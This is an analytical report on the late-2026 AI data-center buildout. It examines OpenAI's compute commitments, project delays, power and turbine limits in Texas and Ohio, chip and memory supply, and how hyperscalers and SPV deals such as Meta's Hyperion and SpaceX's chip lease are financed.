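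SB Energy's record is another reason for caution. It started in 2019 as a developer of renewable power and moved into data centers in 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) found that in June 2026 it was operating about 2.2 GW of solar power and batteries, but no data centers or gas plants. The company warned investors that it could not promise to finish its projects on time "or at all". Such warnings are routine in these filings, but few companies are trying to build a site with eight times the capacity of today's largest as one of their first data centers. SB Energy had hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion on the stock market as early as September, but then considered waiting until December or the next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

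### OpenAI's spending totals

OpenAI is the tenant of four of the eight sites in the table, and it plans to spend more on computing than any one site costs. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over roughly eight years. Early in 2026 the reported total through 2030 was about $600 billion, and it rose to $750 billion in July and $856 billion in September.

The first figure covers a longer period than the others. It is the total of OpenAI's agreements with chip makers, cloud companies and data-center developers, including deals that depended on later conditions. The other three are totals for planned spending on computing by the end of the decade. Yearly averages are easier to compare, assuming those three totals cover the five years from 2026 to 2030.

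| Date | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | about 8 years | $175 billion |
| Early 2026 | $600 billion | through 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | through 2030 | $150 billion |
| September 2026 | $856 billion | through 2030 | $171 billion |

On this measure, OpenAI cut its plans by about a third at the start of 2026 and had reversed nearly all of the cut by September. The comparison is rough, because commitments for new sites tend to fall due late, and the $1.4 trillion was probably never going to be spread evenly.

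Ohio might account for much of the $106 billion increase in the reported total between July and September. Rent would contribute little, because most of it falls after 2030. SB Energy's data center contracts are worth about $430 billion over 20 years for 8.8 GW, or roughly $2.4 billion per gigawatt a year. Chips are the larger expense. If SB Energy adds capacity at an even pace, about 4.4 GW will be open by the end of 2030, and filling it with chips would cost about $115 billion. That is close to the reported increase, though the match may be a coincidence.

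None of these totals is the price of a cluster, and much of the money is rent, which also covers electricity and the owner's profit.

### How much has arrived on time

Stargate, announced in January 2025, planned to invest $500 billion over four years. After 22 months, almost half that time, its largest running site is Abilene, with 0.82 GW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that site represents about $31 billion, or 6% of the planned total. Stargate must have spent more than that, since builders pay for a site long before it opens and other sites are under construction. But its spending would have to grow very quickly to reach $500 billion by early 2029.

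Progress looks better against the older plan that gave the venture its name. Abilene is already worth about three times as much as the $10 billion machine in that plan, and Microsoft's Fairwater site, at about $86 billion in 2028, would come close to the $100 billion one.

Some projects have slipped or shrunk. In January 2026 SB Energy (2026) announced that OpenAI had leased 1.2 GW from it in Milam County, Texas, and expected the first data centers there to enter service from 2026. The November filing listed 753 MW of IT power for Milam County. SB Energy had no data center running by then, although it still expected its first rent before the end of the year. Cooling explains only part of the difference, because even at Epoch AI's higher ratio of 1.4, 753 MW of computers would need about 1.05 GW. Either the project has shrunk or the January figure included more than the site's own demand.

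OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, but this removed little capacity. The plan was to start with up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs and perhaps grow to 31,000. Even if each GPU drew 3,000 watts, as Goldman Sachs assumes for Nvidia's Rubin chips, 31,000 would draw less than 0.1 GW.

Colossus 2 is the best-documented case of a partial delay. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. By June 2026, the projection for July was 1.1 million, and the site's power did not grow between September and November. The site has reached about 80% of the earlier projection, and Epoch AI now expects it to be completed in 2027.

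Colossus 2 and SB Energy's first two sites suggest, very roughly, that between half and four-fifths of the capacity due in 2026 at sites like these had arrived by November. Colossus 2's 1.4 million H100-equivalents would need about 1.2 GW at the current ratio of chips to power, and SB Energy has 0.8 GW under construction. In November the three sites had 0.95 GW, a little under half of the 2.0 GW they should have had by the end of the year if all of it was due in 2026. SB Energy promised only that its first facilities would open from 2026, so counting all of its capacity as due that year is harsh. Without SB Energy, the share is about 80%.

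Three sites are a small sample, and because construction went ahead at all of them, the share for all announced projects must be lower. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), by the data-center research group Uptime Intelligence, counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. North America had 80% of the power in the 2025 proposals, and the largest were multi-gigawatt AI campuses that plan to build their own off-grid power supply. Delays to either the power plant or the data center can make these projects late.

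### The distance to a trillion dollars

New Carlisle, the largest running site, would cost about $39 billion at current prices, or 4% of a trillion dollars. Fairwater, the largest site under construction, will cost about 8% of a trillion dollars when it is finished. Ohio would cost a little over a third of a trillion dollars with one set of chips, or half a trillion at the highest reported cost.

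The largest linked training system is probably further from a trillion dollars than the largest site, because a site's cost is only an upper limit on the cost of any single cluster there. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. If SpaceXAI and Anthropic each used half of Colossus 2, neither could form a cluster there worth more than about $18 billion. New Carlisle has one main user, so a cluster there could be worth up to the full $39 billion if the whole site worked on one model. The largest linked system today is therefore probably worth 2% to 4% of a trillion dollars.

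A developer could exceed that by training across sites. Anthropic's two largest sites would total about $75 billion if it had all of Colossus 2. But one is in Indiana and uses Amazon's chips, while the other is in Tennessee and uses Nvidia's, so splitting one training run between them would be difficult.

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if the trend continued, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's cost of $33,000 per H100-equivalent, that hardware would cost about $82 billion, or about a twelfth of a trillion dollars.

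Ohio is also well below the trend in the cost of the largest sites. If that cost kept doubling every 10 to 13 months from New Carlisle's $39 billion, it would pass $1 trillion by late 2031, a year before Ohio is due to be complete. Ohio's cost of $365 billion to $500 billion at the end of 2032 implies a doubling every 20 to 23 months. At that rate, the largest site would reach $1 trillion in 2034 or 2035.

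The Ohio site was the largest data-center project anyone had announced when OpenAI signed its lease, and its builders are allowing six years for construction. Even at twice that speed, a trillion-dollar site would have to start construction by the end of 2028 to be finished by the end of 2031. Someone could still announce a larger site that opens sooner than the Ohio one.

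## Can enough electricity and enough chips be supplied?

A trillion-dollar cluster would need far less power than the 100 GW Aschenbrenner forecast. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars buys 20 GW, which would use about 175 terawatt-hours (TWh) if it ran all year. That is roughly 4% of annual US generation, compared with over 20% for his cluster. The middle row of the table uses Epoch AI's lower cost, which gives 33 GW including cooling.

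| Load running all year | Electricity | Share of US generation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 175 TWh | 4.1% |
| 33 GW | 289 TWh | 6.8% |
| 100 GW | 876 TWh | 20.6% |

Data centers rarely draw their full power all year, so actual use would be somewhat lower. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) reports that all US data centers together used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and that their share could reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. A single trillion-dollar cluster would therefore use about 1 to 1.5 times as much electricity as all US data centers did in 2023. Aschenbrenner notes that US generation had grown by barely 5% in the decade before he wrote, less than the 6.8% a 33 GW cluster would need.

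### Why grid power takes years

A data center that wants grid power has to apply for a connection. The grid operator then studies whether existing lines and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can't, a utility has to build more before the site can open. In the United States, requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* At that speed, a company that applied in December 2026 would finish the process in the middle of 2031.

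Electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. Transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and buildings, used to take 24 to 30 months to deliver and now take four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), a commentary from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University. It estimates that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 is at risk of delay or cancellation. If all of that were delayed or canceled, just over half would arrive on time, close to the lower end of the range for Colossus 2 and SB Energy's first sites, where between half and four-fifths of the capacity due in 2026 had arrived.

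Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 33 GW campus that got all its electricity from far away would need about five such corridors.

Grid operators also have to sort through many applications for projects that nobody will build. In August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had more than 1,800 requests totaling over 474 GW, about 90% of them from data centers. The state's record demand is a little over 90 GW. In September, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier, and excluded 373 (302.2 GW) from its first group study. The top tier alone would raise the state's record demand by about 70%. Thomas Gleeson,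 who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, similarly describes announcements in general as claims on power, land and equipment, not as consumption.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting for a connection. The same day, ERCOT paused its group study, known as Batch Zero. Walton (2026) reported the delay that week in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. ERCOT also stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on. This part of the pause is more serious for builders who are nearly finished, because it can leave a completed building without power.

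Abbott added a halt on environmental permits on September 21, which ended in mid-November. A widely shared story then claimed Texas had lifted its whole freeze, but the National Law Review found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had ended the grid pause. ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10, and the commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. Abbott also wants data centers to pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need and plans to ask the legislature for rules on noise, water use and distance from neighbors, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

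Goldman Sachs analysts expect electricity supply to tighten only marginally in Texas, because many new power plants are on the way there, but they expect Tennessee, New England and Florida to have little room for more data centers. Texas has nevertheless halted new data center permits pending an ERCOT audit, which suggests that politics can hold up connections even where generation is adequate. Virginia's Loudoun County, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else, voted in September to stop taking new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll of 1,000 likely voters found that 75% would oppose a data center in their own community.

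### Gas as a way around the queue

A developer can avoid much of this by building its own power plant. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American shale gas could supply even the 100 GW cluster. The Marcellus and Utica formations, around Pennsylvania, were producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. He calculated that this could generate just under 150 GW with ordinary generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also make electricity from their exhaust heat.

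He estimated that the cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs would finish in ten months at three wells per rig per month. He expected a combined-cycle plant to take about two years to build. He thought the real obstacles were climate commitments, permits and regulation.

His estimate of the gas supply is reasonable. 100 GW of combined-cycle plants would burn 14.4 billion cubic feet a day, which would take about 1,440 wells if each produced ten million cubic feet a day, as he assumes. Less efficient generators would need about 2,400 wells. Both numbers are higher than his, but 40 rigs could still drill 2,400 wells in 20 months. A 33 GW cluster would use about 13% of the gas that the two formations produced in 2024.

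His estimates for the power plants are out of date. The American manufacturer GE Vernova had a 116 GW backlog of gas turbines in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By early December it was selling slots for 2032. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected to be effectively sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary of his remarks.

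GE Vernova plans to raise its gas-turbine output to 30 GW a year by 2030. Aschenbrenner's cluster would take all of that for more than three years, and a 33 GW cluster would take all of it for 13 months. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that data-center operators are only about a fifth of the company's roughly 100 customers for gas equipment. If they also received a fifth of its output, or 6 GW a year, a 33 GW cluster would need their entire share for five and a half years. Their share of customers is a crude guide to their share of gigawatts, and other manufacturers, such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, also sell turbines. But a buyer who ordered in late 2026 would probably wait four years or more for turbines, twice as long as Aschenbrenner allowed for the entire plant.

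Costs have risen too. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. The gas plant planned for the Ohio campus would cost $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW, or about $3,600 per kilowatt. At that price, 100 GW would cost about $360 billion, compared with Aschenbrenner's figure of $100 billion. Building 33 GW would cost about $120 billion, or 12% of a trillion-dollar budget.

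Some of the demand for gas turbines has been speculative. SoftBank reserved more than 13 GW because it expected a shortage, then canceled reservations in November 2026 at a loss of $3.7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* (2026). It is unclear how many gigawatts it canceled. It had paid $9.5 billion in advance for power equipment, and $6.6 billion of that was still on its books at the end of September, according to Mynavi News' *ソフトバンクG、決算で米欧のAIデータセンター開発計画を説明 OpenAIと最長20年契約* (2026). Other buyers may also be holding more slots than they need. There is no sign yet that cancellations have shortened the wait, since GE Vernova now expects to sign 15 to 20 GW of gas contracts in the fourth quarter, up from an earlier forecast of at least 13 GW.

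Some large sites already generate their own power. The first stages of xAI's Colossus ran on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power. In 2025, however, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. Developers mostly saw their own generators as a stopgap until they could connect to the grid.

### The Ohio campus's power plant

The Pike County campus would be much larger than that. Of the 10 GW of new generation planned there, at least 9.2 GW would come from gas, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Japan promised the $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade and investment agreement with the United States. It has approved government loans for the Ohio plant and for two others in Texas and Pennsylvania, according to Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US*. Each of the three would be larger than any gas plant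 now operating in the United States, the article says. Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, said that no public dollars were involved, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, but that can only be true of American public money.

According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, the department is leasing land at the old uranium plant to an affiliate of SB Energy for the data center, and SB Energy is to build the gas generation. Some accounts describe the power plant as controlled by the US government, but the fact sheet mentions no government ownership or operation of it. The government still has some influence as the landlord and as a party to the trade agreement, though how much it could direct the power plant is unclear.

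The campus would still need the grid even with its own gas plants. With Epoch AI's 20% allowance for cooling and other losses, 8 GW of computers would draw 9.6 GW, slightly more than 9.2 GW of turbines could supply even if they never stopped for maintenance. Howland (2026), in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*, reports a larger plan of about 10.2 GW of gas generation for about 10 GW of data-center load. PJM, which operates the grid in Ohio and a dozen other states, plans to study that proposal. SB Energy has agreed to pay $4.2 billion for new 765-kilovolt lines and four substations, and the campus would also have a new interstate gas pipeline. SB Energy has promised to sell spare power to the grid and, in emergencies, to cut the campus's use or supply backup power.

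Strazik said GE Vernova had a contract for slightly less than 8 GW at a single site in Ohio and had already collected more than half the contract's value. He expected shipments to grow substantially only in 2028 and 2029. The remaining gigawatt or more will have to come from another order. SoftBank has said its $3.7 billion turbine loss is unrelated to the Ohio campus.

Permits are less advanced. Walsh described a first phase of about 6 GW, but in November Ohio regulators were considering a single 1.7 GW plant, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). Together with the 800 MW that OpenAI expects in 2028, mostly over existing lines, the plant would cover only about a quarter of the campus's demand. It could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Conserve Ohio, a statewide group that wants to limit data centers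 to 25 MW, has objected to the project's size and emissions. Gearino (2026) had already reported in May, in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, that analysts saw more pitfalls than promise in the plan.

SoftBank is also looking for power in France, where it plans sites with 5 GW of grid supply and hopes to have 3.1 GW ready by 2031. The French government has fast-tracked connections for 1.3 GW of this in Dunkirk and 1.0 GW in Bosquel. SoftBank is still seeking permits and has no tenant. The French sites would be half the size of the Ohio campus.

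### Training one model at many sites

A developer that could train one model across many sites would not need so much power in one place. Epoch AI tested this idea with a hypothetical 10 GW training run that used about 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site would be next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of new optical fiber would link the sites in a ring.

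The method, called data parallelism, keeps the traffic between sites small. Every site has a complete copy of the model. For each training step, the developer divides a batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing power. Each site calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), showing how to change that parameter to improve the predictions. The sites then combine their gradients and make the same change to every copy. Only the gradients have to travel, and their size depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each site has processed.

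Epoch AI chose a very demanding case, a model with 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research to put that limit at 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would need about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

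Epoch AI allowed the exchange of gradients to take at most 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), which a link of 6 petabits per second would carry in about 190 milliseconds. A signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fiber, so the exchange would take roughly 220 milliseconds.

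Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it would be cheap compared with the data centers.

| Part of the 10 GW system | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data-center buildings | $90 billion |
| Servers | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings and servers. The delay would be at most five days in a 100-day run, and less if the sites could exchange gradients while still computing.

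These numbers are good evidence that distance is not a serious technical obstacle, but there is less evidence from real training runs. Google has trained a model across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has trained one with 340 billion parameters in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Neither run was close to 72 trillion parameters or 23 sites. More sites and links also mean more failures, and the fiber would need permits in many states. Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring single campuses and to split runs mainly when they need more than about 10 GW.

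A trillion-dollar cluster would exceed that threshold. At Epoch AI's average site size, 33 GW would need about 75 sites, and if they were equally far apart, the ring would be about 16,000 km long. A signal would go around it in 80 milliseconds, still within the quarter of a second, but a cluster that size would probably train a larger model and need faster links.

The US grid might have enough power for the cluster. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the grid has room for 76 GW of new data centers if they agree to cut their use for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. The cluster would need over 40% of that room, in competition with every other data center. Splitting it across sites avoids the need for new turbines and giant transmission lines, but most of the sites would still be above 200 MW and so face the long connection process. Epoch AI's conclusion that power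 is unlikely to slow AI much therefore depends on utilities connecting medium-sized sites faster than they have so far.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

The cluster needs the same number of chips however its sites are arranged. An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 cm across on which TSMC builds circuits layer by layer. Aschenbrenner estimates that one wafer yields about 35 H100s. TSMC cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and sends them for packaging. In its main packaging method for AI chips, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), it sets the processor die beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin base with dense wiring.

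High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked and connected vertically so that they can pass data to the processor very quickly. With slower memory, a processor would spend much of its time waiting for the model's parameters. TSMC doesn't make HBM, so it needs supplies from companies such as SK Hynix and Samsung before it can finish a chip. A shortage of wafers, packaging or memory will therefore limit the number of finished chips even if the other two are plentiful.

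Wafers are the least pressing of these limits for a single cluster. At the density in Epoch AI's scenario, 33 GW of data centers would hold about 12 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, each with two dies about the size of an H100's. That is 24 million dies, or about 700,000 wafers. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated TSMC's capacity on its advanced processes at about 400,000 wafers a month, so the cluster would use about 15% of a year's capacity. He also estimated that all the AI chips made in 2024 used between 150,000 and 300,000 wafers.

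Total demand from AI companies is a bigger problem for TSMC. Aschenbrenner forecast that AI chips would need about a quarter of TSMC's 2024 capacity by 2026, all of it by 2028, and four times that capacity by 2030. TSMC had taken about five years to double its output and would have to expand at least twice as fast to meet this demand. A large new factory costs around $20 billion and handles 100,000 wafers a month. Building dozens of them, along with plants for memory and packaging, could cost over $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner worried most that TSMC might not try, because it expected AI demand to grow by only 50% a year.

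Finished chips are a much tighter constraint than wafers. A trillion dollars is about 16 months of worldwide AI capital spending at the 2026 rate of $765 billion a year in the Goldman Sachs baseline. A cluster of that size would have about three times the computing power of all the AI chips in use when Epoch AI did its analysis in 2025. Suppliers would have to turn away nearly every other customer for more than a year, or spread deliveries over several years, and then the oldest chips would be out of date before the last ones arrived.

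In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought packaging and memory would be the main limits on chip production in the near term, but that both would be comparatively easy to expand. He had some evidence that packaging could expand, since TSMC was building new plants that year and Nvidia was finding alternatives to CoWoS. Memory has proved harder to expand, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices, but it also knows its own factory plans better than any outside forecaster.

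Newer AI chips use much less power for the same computation, but they have about as much memory per unit of computing power as older ones. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM. A Blackwell B200, with about 2.5 times the computing power, has 192 GB, or about 77 GB per H100-equivalent. If the ratio of memory to computing power holds, memory production has to grow as fast as computing capacity, while power supply can grow more slowly. Twelve million B200s would need 2.3 billion GB of HBM.

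### Which limit comes first

Electricity is the first limit on a cluster built on one campus, and probably will be into the mid-2030s. A developer who ordered turbines at the end of 2026 would receive them in 2030 to 2032. At the Ohio campus, OpenAI expects full capacity about three years after the first large shipments, which are due in 2028 and 2029. With the same interval, a campus more than three times as large that ordered now would reach full power between 2033 and 2035. Building faster would require tens of gigawatts of existing generation close to one site, along with lines to carry it.

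For a cluster spread over many sites, memory is more likely than electricity to be the first limit until about 2030. The grid may have enough spare capacity, and a developer can use sites that entered the connection queue several years ago. But 12 million GPUs need the same amount of HBM wherever they are installed, and other AI companies want it too. The two limits also affect each other, since a chip shortage reduces demand for power, and construction delays leave chips with nowhere to run.

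That order could change around 2031. If SK Hynix is right about when the memory shortage will end, chips will become easier to buy just as the grid requests filed in 2026 begin to clear. The speed of new power connections would then decide how fast clusters grow. The end of the memory shortage is harder to date than the clearing of the grid requests. Memory makers could expand faster than SK Hynix expects, or demand for phones and personal computers could fall and free up factory capacity, but companies already in a 55-month grid queue cannot easily shorten their wait.

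## Who is paying for the data centers, and how?

The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses brought in. But in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to invest a combined $801 billion, which is $93 billion more than their operating cash flow (the cash left from customers' payments after running costs but before investment). Bond buyers, private lenders and shareholders supply the rest. The loans often go to a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), that exists only to own one campus or one batch of chips.

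### The sources, from largest to smallest

Reuters' *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* (early 2026) added up the money that could be available for data centers over about five years.

| Source | Amount over about five years | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow of the five hyperscalers | $5.5 trillion | Visible Alpha |
| Their investment-grade bonds | $1 trillion | Bank of America |
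| Private lending and infrastructure funds | almost $700 billion | Preqin |
| Asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities | ~$250 billion | Morgan Stanley, $50 billion a year |
| High-yield bonds and leveraged loans | $150 billion | JPMorgan |

The total is about $7.5 trillion. Reuters compared it with $6.6 trillion for the 110 GW of projects then planned, at $60 billion per gigawatt. That leaves about $0.9 trillion, but only if the hyperscalers put all their cash flow into data centers for five years and keep nothing for dividends, share buybacks or other investments.

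That cash flow is still by far the largest source. The five companies spent 38% of it on capital projects in 2020 and 69% in 2025, and they plan to spend 113% in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). Of the five, Alphabet and Microsoft will spend slightly less than they bring in, while Amazon will spend 36% more and Oracle 138% more. A Financial Times article relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Minval adds SpaceX to the group and puts the six companies' cash flow at $760 billion, all of which they will invest. Wall Street forecasters expect them to keep spending more than they bring in for several years, even with profits growing by about 30% a year.

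The five largest hyperscalers issued about $121 billion of corporate bonds in the United States in 2025, over four times their average for 2020 to 2024, and passed that total in the first half of 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). Most buyers want investment-grade debt, rated at least BBB- by S&P or Baa3 by Moody's. Anything lower is high-yield, or junk. JPMorgan estimates that companies will issue $368 billion of investment-grade AI debt in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027. Morgan Stanley had counted $466 billion of AI debt of all grades before the end of 2026. If the two banks count similar deals, about four-fifths of the debt is investment-grade.

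Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market, is harder to measure. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* estimates private credit for AI at about $200 billion. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply $800 billion by 2028 and corporate bonds only $200 billion. The hyperscalers' bond sales have already passed $200 billion, so public markets have supplied more of the money than the bank expected.

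Asset-backed securities are bonds repaid from a particular pool of rents or loans, not from a company's general income. Together with infrastructure debt, they account for roughly $60 billion, by Chicago Booth's count. Moody's reports in *Power without delivery* that a small but growing number of completed data centers have issued them. It also warns lenders that a finished building may still have to wait for electricity before it earns anything.

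Equity is money from investors who own a share of the business and take the first losses. The table already counts most of it, since hyperscalers' shareholders give up the cash that goes into data centers. Companies also raise equity by selling new shares. SpaceX expected to raise about $75 billion in its June 2026 stock-market listing, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX Lines Up Blue Chip Credit Ratings* (2026). Chip makers also buy shares in their own customers.

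Public money is the smallest source. Governments mostly help by giving up taxes or providing land rather than cash, though the Japanese loans for the Ohio campus's gas plants are an exception. Many American states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. Where that tax is 6%, exempting the $26 billion of servers and networking in a gigawatt would save a builder about $1.6 billion, or around 4% of the total cost. The Department of Energy has also offered a former uranium site in Kentucky for a 1.8 GW campus. Kimani, writing for the energy website OilPrice, describes the $100 billion investment there as private.

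### Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion

The most detailed public estimate of how much money US data centers will need comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a Brookings Institution paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School. He estimates that they will need about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to the end of 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

He starts with a typical AI campus that draws 200 MW. After cooling and other losses, about 167 MW reaches the computers, enough for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The building costs $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. That is $41 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling and other losses. Per gigawatt of IT power, the cost is about $49 billion, slightly above Foxconn's figure for Rubin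 and well above Epoch AI's $38 billion.

He then applies that cost to the projects in the pipeline. He expects builders to complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW afterwards. At $41 billion per GW, the first 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. Builders would therefore spend the remaining $2.8 trillion by 2032 on sites that open later, which is a little under 60% of those sites' full cost.

Spending on railroads was about 2.2% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, and spending on highways was 1.1% between 1956 and 1973. Some news reports still give lower figures for AI, $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP, from Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft.

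The $10.3 trillion is better read as the cost of completing the pipeline than as a forecast of what investors will spend. The United States has about 57 GW of data centers now, and completing the 183 GW pipeline would mean adding about 26 GW a year from 2026 to 2032, more than twice what builders planned for 2026. The total averages $1.3 trillion a year in the United States alone, while Lee and Greenbaum's baseline for the whole world reaches only $1.6 trillion by 2031. Van Nieuwerburgh nevertheless considers 183 GW conservative, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

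### Who carries the risk

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic need the computers but lack the credit ratings to borrow on this scale, so they rent from hyperscalers that have them. The hyperscalers rent many of their buildings from property developers and investment funds, which borrow from banks, private lenders and bondholders. Each lender relies on a contract with a company further along the chain.

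Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is Van Nieuwerburgh's main example. Meta sold 80% of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, so debt covered about 90% of a $30 billion project. Meta's own debt was about 25% of its capital at book value at the end of 2025.

Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 on four-year leases that it can renew until 2049. Lenders would not normally finance a building for two decades on a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference. *The Clocks on One Building* (Perera, 2026) reports that the guarantee covers the first 16 years and depends on conditions in the contract. S&P thought the guarantee would repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases and rated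 the notes A+, one notch below Meta.

So Meta carries most of the risk that the campus loses value, although the debt does not appear on its balance sheet. American accounting rules require a company to include a venture only if it controls the decisions that matter most to the venture's finances, and Meta says it does not control those decisions. Beignet pays 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt. In July 2026, Meta used the same structure for a second site, in El Paso, Texas, with $12.5 billion of debt for about $14 billion of costs. Moody's found that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which are off their balance sheets.

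Van Nieuwerburgh worries that lenders can no longer easily see how much of their money depends on the same few tenants. He told reporters that the opacity of the SPVs was "somewhat reminiscent of what happened in the subprime mortgage crisis", though he does not think distress is imminent. In a November working paper, he and Zijin Su modeled an expansion in which debt paid for nearly 60% of the cost. When they assumed that a missed payment at one company could not spread to others, private losses in a bad scenario fell by roughly 30%, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. This modeled result does not estimate how likely the bad scenario is.

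Much of the risk ultimately falls on savers, because insurers and pension funds buy investment-grade bonds to back annuities, life insurance and pensions. AI debt makes up a growing share of those bonds.

### SpaceX's chip lease, step by step

Hyperion's investors financed a building that should last for decades. Lending against chips is riskier, since a chip may be uncompetitive within a few years. The largest chip-backed deal so far is a package of about $44 billion that the investment firm Apollo Global Management and the bank Goldman Sachs arranged for SpaceX in December 2026.

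A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) called Saturn Funding Trust sells notes, a form of bond, to investors and passes the money to a second entity, which buys Nvidia's Rubin chips and leases them to SpaceX for about five years (UA.News, *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV*, 2026). Nvidia is due to deliver the chips between January and June 2027. SpaceX's rent then pays the noteholders' interest and repays their principal.

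The notes come in three parts, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*.

| Notes | Amount | Yield | Final maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, shorter | $4.4 billion | 7.66% | April 2031 |
| Senior, longer | $25.2 billion | 8.259% | April 2033 |
| Subordinated | $2.6 billion | 8.36% | April 2033 |

These total $32 billion, and bank loans make up much of the rest of the package. If rent falls short, senior noteholders get their money before subordinated ones.

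The second entity will buy about $47.3 billion of chips, according to World Journal's *SpaceX發債320億美元買Nvidia晶片 銀行先設防*. Neither the number of chips nor their price is public. At the prices Goldman Sachs and Foxconn use for Rubin, the money would buy roughly 375,000 to 590,000 GPUs, which would need 1.5 to 1.8 GW of IT power, about the planned size of Colossus 2.

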